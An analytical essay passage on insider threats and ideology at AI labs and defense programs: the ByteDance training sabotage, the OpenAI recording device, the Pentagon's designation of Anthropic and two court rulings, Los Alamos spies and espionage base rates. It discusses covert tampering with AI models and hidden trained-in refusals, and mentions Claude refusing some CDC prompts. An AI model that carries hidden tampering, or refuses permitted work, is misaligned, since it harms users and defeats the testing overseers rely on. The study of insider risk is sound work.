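Sabotage is the act that would most tempt a safety pessimist. The best-known example at an AI developer involved an intern at ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok. In October 2024, ByteDance said the intern had maliciously interfered with model training for a research project and that it had dismissed the intern in August. It denied rumours that the sabotage had affected more than 8,000 graphics processors and cost tens of millions of dollars, and said its commercial models were unaffected.

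Chinese media reported that the intern acted out of unhappiness with how the team shared out its resources, though a pessimist could have done the same thing to slow AI down. In AI research, resources can mean the computing time a person needs to finish an experiment. ByteDance didn't confirm this motive, and the intern reportedly denied responsibility. The intern also co-wrote an image-generation paper that won a best paper award at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, that December. This success fits better with competing for resources than with wanting to slow the field down, though it doesn't rule that out.

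If the reports are right, the intern acted on a personal grievance, and Shaw and Sellers' critical path describes the case better than any theory about ideology. The dispute over computing time could be the stressor, and a team that ignored it could have made things worse. In November 2024, ByteDance sued the intern in a Beijing court for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) and a public apology. There appear to be no reports of a ruling, so both the act and the motive remain unproven in court.

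### The recording device at OpenAI

On 13 October 2026, the US Justice Department announced the arrest of an OpenAI engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, who was charged with installing a hidden audio recorder in an executive conference room. The device was concealed in toilet paper behind a television. According to *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, a court filing also alleged that Alfozan used an internal AI tool to look for documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. He allegedly wanted to know which executives were most likely to meet Saudi ministers.

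Alfozan, a Saudi national, was regularly in touch with a member of the Saudi royal family who wanted to hire him for a new AI business in Saudi Arabia. That makes career or money a plausible motive. He could also have acted out of loyalty to his country or under pressure, and his nationality doesn't help distinguish between these motives. His lawyers didn't respond to Reuters' request for comment. Prosecutors have only charged him so far, and his motive is unknown.

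Alfozan's arrest can't have prompted OpenAI to dismiss the three safety researchers, despite the order of events in the Free Press Journal's account. A surveillance image in the charging document shows him looking behind the television on 5 October, four days after the dismissals. OpenAI may have been worried about espionage before then for other reasons.

Several former employees told Reuters that the discovery of the device did not surprise them. Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices said staff had been complaining about security since before ChatGPT launched in 2022. OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, and anyone with access could see details of many projects unrelated to their own work. The repository's size and complexity may once have protected it, but AI agents can now search that much material. OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work, including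 model weights, elsewhere under strict controls.

These complaints suggest that wide access could explain insider acts at OpenAI even if ideology played no part. By complaining, employees were also trying to reduce the opportunities for theft. One of Reuters' sources said that in August 2026, before the arrest, a senior executive moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security infrastructure.

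Vetting might also help if it asks the right questions. Gekker and colleagues include vetting adapted to sensitive AI work among their priorities for the field, but the experts they consulted did not rate it among the ten most important. Asking an engineer about effective altruism would probably reveal nothing about an approach from a foreign investor, but asking about outside job offers and foreign contacts might. Those questions would have been just as relevant to Ding.

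### A believer at Google, and a leak from Meta

Blake Lemoine's disclosures at Google in 2022 are better evidence that a belief about AI can lead someone to break confidentiality. Lemoine, an engineer testing the company's unreleased chatbot LaMDA, came to believe it was sentient and deserved rights. After executives rejected his case, he gave documents to a US senator's office, spoke to the Washington Post and published an edited conversation with LaMDA under his own name. Google placed him on leave for breaching confidentiality and dismissed him that July, but neither the company nor prosecutors appear to have taken him to court. Publishing the conversation was probably a leak, although some of his disclosures might count as whistleblowing. His main motive was almost certainly his belief about LaMDA. That belief concerned the welfare of an AI system, so he doesn't fit neatly into any of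 the four groups. It also had more to do with his religious views and his conversations with LaMDA than with a shared culture at Google, where most colleagues who commented publicly disagreed with him. But he could hardly have formed it at a firm without an advanced chatbot, so his case supports the idea that work on AI can create motives that other jobs don't.

Meta released its LLaMA model to the research community in February 2023 (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). About a week later, someone posted a link to the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board. By then many researchers outside Meta had legitimate copies, and nobody has shown that an employee was responsible. The person may have wanted to make AI free for everyone, or to impress other people on the board. This leak, like that of Mistral's Miqu, can't count as an ideologically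 motivated act without evidence of who did it and why.

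## The Pentagon's argument that Anthropic's beliefs make it a security risk

In 2026 the US government made a version of this claim about an entire company. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of hiding behind the "sanctimonious rhetoric of 'effective altruism'" and ordered the Pentagon to designate it a supply chain risk, a legal label for suppliers that could compromise government systems. Two federal courts have since reviewed the decision and reached opposite results.

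The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the Pentagon and Anthropic were discussing a new deployment of Claude, the company's AI model. As Judge Rita Lin recounted in the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon wanted a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. Dario Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance that AI makes possible. On 24 February, Hegseth gave the company three days to accept. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, and the next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial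 activity with the company. He signed the formal designation on 3 March.

### Emil Michael's reasoning

The government's written case is a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, who was also negotiating the contract with Amodei. Michael described a risk that had grown in stages:

1. Anthropic insisted on terms stricter than the law, which he saw as an attempt to gain an "operational veto".
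2. It asked for a role in approving operational decisions.
3. It used the negotiations for publicity and became increasingly hostile in the press.
4. During active military operations, its leaders questioned a use of Claude that the existing contract clearly allowed.

Michael later explained two of these points in court declarations. The approval role referred to a meeting on 4 December 2025. He said Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon there that it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of their limits. The questioning was a comment that an unnamed Anthropic executive made to a software vendor. The government's record does not show whether the executive was worried about the law, morality or Claude's ability to do the job. Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

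From this history, Michael concluded that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of an operation if the company felt someone had crossed its red lines. In a declaration on 17 March, he called it "reasonably likely" that the company's leaders would alter the model or shut it off. In his second declaration a week later, he omitted that prediction and discussed only the risk from updates to the model. By the summer, government lawyers were arguing that Anthropic might secretly alter a model before delivering it, to reflect the company's "moral and policy judgments".

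Michael has also publicly pointed to the company's "constitution, their culture, their people". The constitution sets out the values Anthropic wants Claude to have, so it concerns the product. Culture and people are more relevant to insider risk, but a complaint about them needs to explain what those people would do. The government also raised the foreign nationals on Anthropic's staff as a security concern, presumably because another country could pressure them, which would be coercion rather than ideology. Rival labs also recruit from around the world. Lin's order does not discuss the concern about foreign nationals.

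The Pentagon sees Anthropic itself, one of its contractors, as the insider. Anthropic's beliefs are not in dispute, but the government had to show that the company had misused its access or was likely to.

### What the government knew before the dispute

The Pentagon's security agency had vetted Anthropic for 18 months before giving it a Top Secret facility clearance, which allows a company to support classified projects. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users included the limits on autonomous warfare and mass surveillance the whole time, and the Pentagon recorded no supply chain concern about the company until March 2026.

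This doesn't prove that Anthropic was safe, because vetting officers can check a company's ownership and security procedures without learning how its executives would behave if they objected to a war. But it does make Anthropic's beliefs a poor explanation for the Pentagon's change of mind. Anthropic had argued publicly for AI safety for years, but by early 2026 it had also publicly refused a contract term that the Pentagon now considered essential.

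### Judge Lin's ruling

On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She called the government's record "slim" because Michael's memo supplied the entire rationale and he wrote it three days after Trump and Hegseth announced their decisions. Pentagon regulations require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Hegseth relied on one by the official who was negotiating with the company.

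By then, little remained of the technical part of the argument. Anthropic had described to the court in detail how the military uses Claude, and the government did not dispute the description. The company hands over a finished model and then can't access it, change it, shut it down or see what users ask it. The model does not change by itself. To update it, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test before the Pentagon decides whether to deploy it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, and no longer argued that Anthropic could interfere during an operation.

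The government's remaining argument was about trust. Its lawyers argued that a company so hostile in public might turn to sabotage if it couldn't get its way in negotiations. Lin thought they had never explained why a company that openly insisted on a contract term would secretly poison a model. The law Hegseth had used, section 3252 of the military code, concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. Lin read it as aimed at "covert acts or hacks, not overt, public positions regarding contract terms".

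She also found that the government retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, in violation of the First Amendment. She based this partly on how officials behaved while they supposedly feared sabotage. At the meeting on 24 February, Hegseth also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude, which would have meant treating the company as essential to national security. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, its new model with advanced hacking abilities.

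These facts are strong evidence that officials did not expect imminent sabotage, but weaker evidence about whether sabotage was possible. When Lin decided the case, the government had offered almost nothing to contradict Anthropic's technical account, including its description of the testing. Banerjee and Aarne's study of secret tampering treats hidden changes to a model as a realistic threat. With better evidence, the government might have argued that its tests could miss such a change, but the same argument would apply to every AI supplier, including those that had accepted the Pentagon's terms.

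### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

Hegseth had relied on a second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Challenges under it go straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. On 25 September, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao upheld the exclusion of Claude from the Pentagon's supply chain. Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

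The 2018 law covers the risk that someone will sabotage a system or "otherwise manipulate" it, including to "deny" its operation. Anthropic argued that these words imply ill intent. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by CCIA, a technology trade association that had filed a brief supporting Anthropic, explains how the majority disagreed. Katsas took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to grant something. Neither meaning requires a bad motive or secrecy, so the question was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it".

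On that reading, the Pentagon had an easier case to make. Katsas wrote that it had "ample support" for seeing a national security risk (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). He noted that the restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. In one case that Lin also discussed, the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and Lin found no sign that the agency suspected malice.

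The two courts' conclusions differ on almost every point that matters here:

| | Judge Lin | D.C. Circuit majority |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 | Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Does the law require something hostile or covert? | Yes | No |
| Main reason the Pentagon acted | Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
| Did Anthropic get a fair chance to respond? | No | Yes |
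| Result | Designation unlawful | Exclusion lawful |

The rulings differ partly because the courts were applying different laws. Lin was also ruling on Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on contractors' business with Anthropic, which were much broader than an exclusion from military systems and came with insults about the company's politics. But the courts also disagreed about why the Pentagon acted. The D.C. Circuit gave the Pentagon more deference on national security, and accepted that the Pentagon would have objected to the contract term whatever Anthropic had said in public.

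Henderson thought Congress had written the 2018 law to stop "nefarious actors" from committing "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". She objected that, on the majority's reading, any contractor willing and able to enforce a restriction the Pentagon considers unreasonable is not just a risk but a certainty. *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or ‘spectacular overreach’* (Whitford, 2026) reports that she had already called the Pentagon's actions "spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) also criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

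Neither ruling is necessarily final. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, a history of the litigation. Anthropic argued that the decision exposes US companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to a rehearing. In California, the government had appealed against an earlier, temporary order by Lin, and both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. There appear to be no public reports of an appeal against her August judgment.

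### A supplier that might refuse

The Pentagon's best argument, which doesn't assume that anyone at Anthropic would commit sabotage, is that a commander who relies on Claude during an operation needs to know that it will be available for the next task. If the contract forbids lethal autonomous warfare, someone has to decide, possibly within minutes, whether a partly automated strike counts, and Anthropic might disagree with the commander. The D.C. Circuit noted that a dispute had already come up over whether the contract barred Claude's use in an overseas operation. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, made this argument against Lin's decision. Thayer, who also filed a brief supporting the government, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects when a supplier that the military depends on reserves control over lawful military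 uses.

Belief makes this problem worse because a company that acts on principle is hard to sway with money. Anthropic told Lin's court that dropping its limits would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". It kept them even though it estimated that the government's response could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. A supplier that cared only about money would probably have signed. If Anthropic will risk that much over two restrictions, the Pentagon can reasonably expect it to stand by them in a crisis, and perhaps to add a third later.

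However, Anthropic has few ways to act on a refusal at short notice. It can't switch off a model that the Pentagon already has. It could decline to supply the next one, or complain that the military had broken the contract, but both would take time. The military could prepare by keeping a second supplier, and Hegseth told Anthropic in February that there were many to choose from. A refusal trained into the model is more dangerous in an emergency, because it takes effect without anyone at Anthropic acting. Testing the model on realistic military tasks is the obvious way to find such refusals early, and the Pentagon already does this.

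### Open objection as evidence of sabotage

The argument is much weaker as a prediction of secret tampering. Unlike a contractual limit, sabotage works only if the customer doesn't know about it. Anthropic told the Pentagon exactly which uses it objected to, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Someone planning to corrupt a model would do better to accept every term, keep the contract and say nothing.

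But open objection could be a warning sign, because it reveals a disagreement that most suppliers may not have. Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 suppliers dislike the military's terms, and ten of those would secretly tamper with their products. Would-be tamperers mostly keep quiet, so only one of the ten objects openly, compared with half of the other 990 that dislike the terms.

| | Would tamper | Would not tamper | Chance of tampering |
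|---|---|---|---|
| Object openly | 1 | 495 | 0.2% |
| Dislike the terms but keep quiet | 9 | 495 | 1.8% |
| Have no objection | 0 | 9,000 | 0% |

The Pentagon can't tell the two quiet groups apart. Together they contain 9 tamperers among 9,504 suppliers, or about 0.09%, compared with 1 among the 496 suppliers that object openly, or about 0.2%. A supplier that objects openly is therefore roughly twice as likely to tamper, and Michael's suspicion would be correct in that limited sense. But excluding every objector would remove 495 honest suppliers and miss nine of the ten tamperers. It would also give other suppliers with doubts a reason to keep them private. In a brief to Lin's court, 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the government's actions would discourage professional debate about the technology's risks.

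The numbers are invented, and the result would change if suppliers often turned to sabotage after losing an open argument. The government's lawyers suggested Anthropic might do this, but gave no example of a supplier that had.

### What the rulings say about individual staff

Neither court decided whether Anthropic's employees are more likely than other people to leak, steal or sabotage for a cause. The D.C. Circuit did not need to, because it read the 2018 law as making a supplier's reasons irrelevant. That reading helps the Pentagon exclude a company whose terms it doesn't want, but it doesn't support the idea that belief adds to the danger, because a company that imposed the same restrictions to avoid lawsuits would pose the same risk under the law.

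Lin's reasoning is more useful, because a lab's security team could make the same leap from an employee's open criticism to suspecting sabotage. But her decision limits what the government can do to its critics. It doesn't stop a private company from watching staff who sign letters, and Lin didn't find that dissenters never become insider threats.

The court record also contains no evidence that an Anthropic employee misused access to the Pentagon's systems. The Pentagon told Lin's court about an audit of Anthropic's technology for malicious or unintended intrusions, but did not claim that it had found any wrongdoing. The closest thing to an allegation against an individual concerns the executive's comment to the software vendor. That comment was a question asked under the executive's own name, which is open dissent at most, and Lin found that the executive had taken no further action.

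The record contains one probable insider act, but Anthropic was the victim. On 27 February, Amodei sent staff a memo attacking the Pentagon and OpenAI, which had just announced its own military deal. On 4 March, The Information published what it said was the text, which a recipient had probably leaked. Government lawyers later cited the article as evidence of Anthropic's attitude, although it appeared the day after the formal designation. Nobody has publicly identified the source, and the motive is unknown. The person might have wanted to expose Amodei's views, rally support for the company or embarrass it.

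The technical facts that undermined Michael's memo would also limit a rogue employee. If Anthropic can't reach a model after delivering it, neither can one of its engineers. The engineer would have to corrupt a new model during training, hide the change from colleagues, and get it past the Pentagon's tests. Labs have reason to guard against this, and some have hired intelligence veterans to watch for insiders. But the government's case was mostly about what Anthropic's leaders might order.

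An employee who trains Claude to refuse certain tasks because company policy requires it is doing their job, even if the Pentagon dislikes the result. The same employee would be an insider threat if they secretly added a refusal that Anthropic had agreed to remove. So would a colleague who supported the military and secretly removed a refusal that Anthropic wanted to keep.

Staff who share Anthropic's red lines have little reason to act covertly while management defends those lines. They would be more tempted if the company gave in, because they could then feel betrayed. If Anthropic had accepted the terms the Pentagon wanted, against the convictions of its staff, the Pentagon would have had more reason to worry about individual employees.

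## Defense and intelligence: Los Alamos and the cleared workforce

Los Alamos, the secret laboratory in New Mexico where the United States built the first atomic bombs, employed many people with strong political commitments. Some of its scientists had fled fascism in Europe, and some had joined or supported communist groups in the 1930s. Many thought their work could decide the future of the world. At least four people who worked there during the Second World War spied for the Soviet Union, and all four had communist or left-wing sympathies.

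### What the four spies did

Klaus Fuchs was a German physicist who had joined the Communist Party before he fled the Nazis in 1933. He began passing secrets to the Soviets in 1941, while working on Britain's bomb project, and moved to Los Alamos with a British team in 1944. There he worked on implosion, which uses explosives to squeeze a ball of plutonium until it detonates, and he gave a Soviet courier a detailed description of the bomb. Los Alamos National Laboratory still regards him as by far the most damaging of its wartime spies. Fuchs confessed in 1950 and spent nearly a decade in prison. He explained that he had believed the Western allies were deliberately letting Germany and the Soviet Union fight each other to the death.

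The physicist Theodore Hall arrived at Los Alamos aged 18. In October 1944, while he was on leave in New York, he and a friend looked for someone who could pass information to Moscow. Half a century later, Hall said he had feared what the US might do if it alone had the bomb, especially if it fell into a depression after the war. US officials never prosecuted him.

David Greenglass was an Army machinist and a young communist. His brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg, recruited him through Greenglass's wife, who brought him the request when she visited. Greenglass made models of the explosive lenses that triggered the plutonium bomb, and gave the Soviets a sample of part of the trigger. He also accepted $500 from their courier.

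The fourth spy, Oscar Seborer, was unknown to the public for about seventy years, until Klehr and Haynes (2019) identified him in *Project SOLO and the Seborers* from declassified FBI files. Seborer was an engineering student who joined the Army in 1942, worked at Los Alamos from 1944 to 1946 and helped monitor the first test explosion. His contact was Isidore Needleman, a lawyer for the Soviet trading company in New York and a college friend of Seborer's eldest brother. Needleman told an FBI informant that Seborer had handed over "the formula for the 'A' bomb". But a 1947 KGB message described his group of sources as hardly used, and exactly what he gave the Soviets is still unknown. Seborer fled to the Soviet bloc with a brother in the early 1950s and died in Moscow in 2015, reportedly still a communist.

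Fuchs, Hall and Seborer very probably spied mainly out of commitment to a cause. Greenglass is harder to classify because he shared the cause but was also helping his family and took money. The Soviet Union was an American ally at the time, so all four could tell themselves that they were helping a friendly country.

The laboratory's culture probably did little to produce these beliefs. Fuchs and Greenglass were communists before they arrived, and Seborer came from a communist family. Hall is the best parallel for an AI lab, because he said he was worried about the technology he was building and who would control it. However, he gave this explanation only after his spying became public, so it deserves less weight than one written in 1944 would.

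### Colleagues who did not spy

Similar beliefs were fairly common among people at Los Alamos who, as far as anyone knows, gave the Soviets nothing. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director, had many communist friends, and his wife and his brother Frank had both been party members. Frank also worked on the project, as did Philip Morrison, a former communist who helped assemble the bomb dropped on Nagasaki.

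In the winter of 1942–43, Oppenheimer's friend Haakon Chevalier told him of someone who could get technical information to the Soviets. Oppenheimer refused, but he was slow to report the approach and then lied about parts of it. Army counterintelligence officers followed him and tapped his phone, and in 1943 one recommended that the Army remove him. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, rejected the recommendation because he thought Oppenheimer was essential. The government revoked Oppenheimer's security clearance in 1954 and voided that decision in 2022.

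The officers missed all four spies. The British had vouched for Fuchs, and Hall was a teenager with little political record. Needleman had advised Seborer's eldest brother, Max, never to formally join the Communist Party, so even a complete list of members would not have included him.

Security officers began to suspect Seborer after the war, when he worked on naval sonar. In August 1949 his commanding officer recommended removing him as a security risk, but a review board overturned the decision three weeks later and asked for more investigation. He moved to another naval job, where a former colleague reported him again, and he resigned in 1951. His brother Stuart, who probably belonged to the same spy ring, faced a similar inquiry at the Army. Stuart swore that he was "vigorously and emphatically opposed to communists and communism", and the Army dropped the case. Klehr and Haynes point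 out that these reviews found communist associations but no hint of espionage. The FBI learned about the spying only because Needleman confided in someone who told the Bureau.

The officers who distrusted Seborer were right about him, but their evidence would have looked much the same for an innocent man with the same relatives. Asking the brothers what they believed didn't help either, because spies have the most reason to lie about their beliefs.

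Suppose, for illustration, that 5,000 people worked at the laboratory at some point during the war, and 200 of them had communist ties as close as those of the four spies. On these figures, 4 of the 200 spied, or 2%, compared with none of the other 4,800. People with such ties were therefore much more likely to spy than their colleagues, but 98% of them did not. Excluding all 200 would have stopped the four spies, but it would also have removed 196 loyal workers, including the project's director. Security officers would also have had to identify everyone with such ties, and they overlooked the four spies.

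Each of the spies had a trusted go-between. Fuchs knew other German communists in exile, Hall had a close friend, Greenglass had his wife, and Seborer had Needleman. Such a contact may have mattered as much as the strength of their beliefs, though Oppenheimer's refusal shows that having one wasn't enough.

Officers could also mistake an honest objector for a spy. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, left Los Alamos in late 1944 for reasons of conscience, after he learned that Germany had given up trying to build a bomb. By his own account, when he asked to leave, the laboratory's intelligence chief produced a thick file accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the bomb's secrets. Rotblat refuted enough of the details that his superiors let him go. He later won the Nobel Peace Prize for his work against nuclear weapons.

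### A rate for Los Alamos

The laboratory grew from a few hundred people in 1943 to several thousand by the end of the war. Because its average size is uncertain, the table shows the rate for three possible averages, each over three years. It counts each of the four spies once and gives rates per million person-years because later figures in this section are very small.

| Assumed average staff | Person-years | Known spies per million person-years |
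|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3,000 | 1,330 |
| 2,000 | 6,000 | 670 |
| 4,000 | 12,000 | 330 |

Even if 2,000 is exactly right, four cases are too few to estimate the underlying rate precisely. It could plausibly be anywhere from about 180 to 1,700 per million person-years.

Choosing Los Alamos also inflates the figure, because the laboratory is famous partly for its spies. The wider Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people at its peak. If ten of them spied over two years, the rate would be 50 per million person-years, less than a tenth of the middle estimate for Los Alamos. Most of the project's workers built or ran factories and knew nothing the Soviets badly wanted. A high rate at Los Alamos could therefore reflect the value of its secrets and Soviet intelligence's efforts to get them, as well as the politics of its staff.

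### Americans who spied from 1947 to 2015

The best public data on motive in the modern security services come from the Pentagon's personnel security research centre. Its report *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) covers 209 Americans who committed espionage or closely related offences. Most were convicted of those offences. The report also includes people who defected, died before trial, received immunity or pleaded guilty to a lesser offence, if there was clear evidence that they had spied or tried to.

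Over the years, several coders inferred each person's motives from press reports, court papers and books, and ranked the motives when someone seemed to have more than one. The category closest to ideology is "divided loyalties", which Herbig defines as putting a commitment to another country or cause before the United States. The table shows each person's only or primary motive, grouped by when they began.

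| | 1947–79 | 1980–89 | 1990–2015 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 68 | 74 | 67 | 209 |
| Money | 30 (44%) | 47 (64%) | 25 (37%) | 102 (49%) |
| Divided loyalties | 15 (22%) | 13 (18%) | 24 (36%) | 52 (25%) |
| Disgruntlement | 12 (18%) | 5 (7%) | 10 (15%) | 27 (13%) |
| Other | 11 (16%) | 9 (12%) | 8 (12%) | 28 (13%) |

"Other" covers ingratiation (trying to win someone's favour), coercion, thrills and a desire for recognition.

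Divided loyalties were the main motive twice as often in the most recent period as in the 1980s, and almost as often as money. Part of the increase may come from a change in what authorities chose to prosecute. Classic espionage, in which someone passes controlled secrets to a foreign government, made up 95% of cases in the 1980s but 78% after 1990. The rest were leaks to the press or public, breaches of export controls, theft of trade secrets and work as an unregistered foreign agent.

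The share also depends heavily on how one counts mixed motives. Divided loyalties were the only motive for 20 of the 209 people (10%), the only or primary motive for 25%, and at least part of the motive for 31%. Mixed motives became more common over time, or at least coders found more of them. About a third of people in the earliest group had more than one motive, compared with two-thirds in the most recent.

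Some of the coding is debatable too. Lawrence Franklin, a Pentagon official, shared secrets because he thought he could prevent a war between Israel and Iran. Herbig discusses him among people who spied to ingratiate themselves, but another coder might count preventing a war as a cause. The coders also had no interviews, and in some cases their only evidence was what the spy said after getting caught. Herbig warns that by then spies tend to judge their past intentions generously.

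A bigger problem is that "divided loyalties" combines loyalty to a country with loyalty to a cause. Of the 65 people motivated at least partly by divided loyalties, 34 were naturalised US citizens. Many of them may have acted out of attachment to the country where they grew up rather than a belief about how the world should be run. Ben-Ami Kadish, an Army engineer who gave Israel about 150 classified documents and took no money, could be classified either way. So 25% is probably too high for the share of these spies who acted mainly on the kind of belief that matters at an AI lab.

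In 2013 the UK's Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure (CPNI), a government body that advised organisations on security, published its *Insider Data Collection Study* of more than 120 cases from the public and private sectors. The study counted ideology and loyalty separately. The primary motive was financial gain in 47% of cases, ideology in 20%, and loyalty to friends, family or country in 14%.

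The British sample is broader than Herbig's. CPNI's *Insider Misuse of IT Systems*, guidance that drew on its collection of cases, lists fraud, sabotage, illegal database searches and the corruption of business processes alongside the removal of sensitive information. Fraud is usually committed for money, so including it should lower the share of ideological cases. Organisations also choose which cases to tell researchers about, and a bank may be more willing to discuss a thief it caught than an employee who exposed something embarrassing.

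Neither study had a comparison group of colleagues who did nothing, so a share of 20% or 25% doesn't show that people with strong beliefs are more dangerous.

### Is ideology the reason or the excuse?

Some writers doubt that ideology motivates spies. John Irvin argues that insiders spy for the psychological rewards of serving a cause, such as feeling righteous or superior, and that ideology mainly gives them a justification. He compares this to speeding, which nobody does simply because they own a car.

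This is a useful warning against taking a spy's stated motives at face value. It would also explain why so few people with the same beliefs ever spy, since only some of them need to feel superior. But it is hard to test, because one can redescribe almost any principled act as a way to feel good about oneself. And if someone would never have betrayed an employer without a cause to excuse it, the cause helped bring about the betrayal, even if vanity was also a motive.

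### Which spies get caught

Known leaks probably overstate how many insiders act for a cause, but known espionage cases may understate it. A spy who serves a foreign government out of conviction wants to stay hidden and often takes no money, so investigators have no unexplained bank deposits to find.

Several ideological spies in Herbig's study stayed hidden for decades. Walter Kendall Myers, a State Department analyst, and his wife Gwendolyn spied for Cuba for about 30 years without pay. The FBI arrested Kadish in 2008 for spying he did between 1979 and 1985. Marta Velazquez, a government lawyer, had been a Cuban agent since 1983, but the public learned of it only in 2013. Given these delays, other ideological spies may have retired undetected.

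However, careless volunteers of every kind are easy to catch. Investigators intercepted a quarter of those who began spying after 1990 before they passed on anything. An angry employee who emails an embassy may be more likely to end up in the data than a careful professional working for cash. The known cases don't show which effect is larger.

The Cuban cases also differ from the claim about AI labs because the spies opposed their employer's mission before they joined. Velazquez recruited Ana Montes, RAND's example of a spy recruited through conviction, while both were connected with the same graduate school. Montes then made a career at the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which gathers intelligence for the Pentagon. A Cuban official likewise told Myers to look for a job with access to secrets. These cases are a reason to worry about infiltration, but they offer little evidence about staff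 who join because they believe in the mission.

### A rate for the cleared workforce

To estimate how often cleared Americans spy, one needs a count of spies and a count of person-years. Many of the 209 were not really insiders. Those without a clearance included a pizza parlour clerk and a Taekwondo instructor, and the most common way for such people to get secrets was to have an accomplice with access. Only 138 are known to have held a clearance when they began, of whom 37 began between 1990 and 2015. The calculation for that later period makes four assumptions:

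1. The 37 people are all the relevant cases, and each counts once.
2. The period lasted 26 years.
3. An average of three million people held clearances. The government counted more than five million eligible people in 2013, but many of them had no current access to secrets, and the total was lower in some earlier years.
4. Divided loyalties were the main motive for 36% of the 37, as they were for everyone who began in those years. That gives about 13 people.

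Three million people over 26 years makes 78 million person-years. The 37 known spies therefore amount to 0.47 per million person-years, and the 13 who acted mainly from divided loyalties amount to 0.17. The table shows how the results change if the third assumption is wrong.

| Average number of cleared people | Person-years | Known spies per million person-years | With divided loyalties as main motive |
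|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 52 million | 0.71 | 0.25 |
| 3 million | 78 million | 0.47 | 0.17 |
| 4 million | 104 million | 0.36 | 0.13 |

On the middle estimate, a workforce of 10,000 cleared people would average one known spy with divided loyalties about every 600 years, or about 0.17 per million person-years. The rate is about the same when calculated from all 138 cleared spies since 1947, using the same three million people and the overall 25% share of spies with divided loyalties.

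The fourth assumption may be too high, because the people without a clearance included several members of a Cuban spy ring in Florida, who probably raised the share for the whole group. The first assumption is certainly too low, since some spies remain unknown. If investigators had found only one spy in ten, the total rate would be about 5 per million person-years, still less than 1% of the middle estimate for Los Alamos.

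That gap does not measure the effect of belief. Millions of cleared people handle payrolls, supplies or maintenance and know little that a foreign power would want. The government also vetted them more thoroughly than it vetted wartime recruits. In addition, American codebreakers read some Soviet cables from the 1940s, which exposed spies like Hall whom an ordinary investigation might have missed.

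The rate also leaves out most leaks. Herbig profiles eight leakers, including Chelsea Manning, but the data omit officials who tell a reporter something classified and never face charges, though this happens far more often than espionage. These figures therefore can't show how often cleared staff do what AI lab staff have allegedly done, such as telling a journalist about an unreleased project.

### Edward Snowden

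Edward Snowden was a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), the US service that intercepts communications. In 2013 he gave journalists a very large collection of secret documents, including proof that the NSA was collecting the phone records of millions of Americans. Prosecutors charged him that June with theft and two offences under the Espionage Act. He had already left the country, and Russia later gave him asylum and citizenship.

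Snowden came from a family of government employees and had enlisted in the Army during the Iraq war. As late as 2009 he wrote angrily online about people who leaked secrets to newspapers. He said his view changed as he learned what the NSA was doing, and that by leaking he was keeping his oath to defend the Constitution. If so, his grievance came from the mission, as Thompson and Bunderson's theory of broken ideological contracts would predict. A security interview about his beliefs in 2009 would probably have shown that he was patriotic and disliked leakers.

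The House Intelligence Committee gave a different account in 2016. It described Snowden as a disgruntled employee who began downloading documents in bulk in July 2012, about two weeks after he was reprimanded for quarreling with managers. That would fit Shaw and Sellers' critical path, with the reprimand as the stressor. The committee also said most of the documents had nothing to do with Americans' privacy. Snowden's supporters dispute much of the report, and the committee had reasons to think badly of him because it was responsible for overseeing the NSA.

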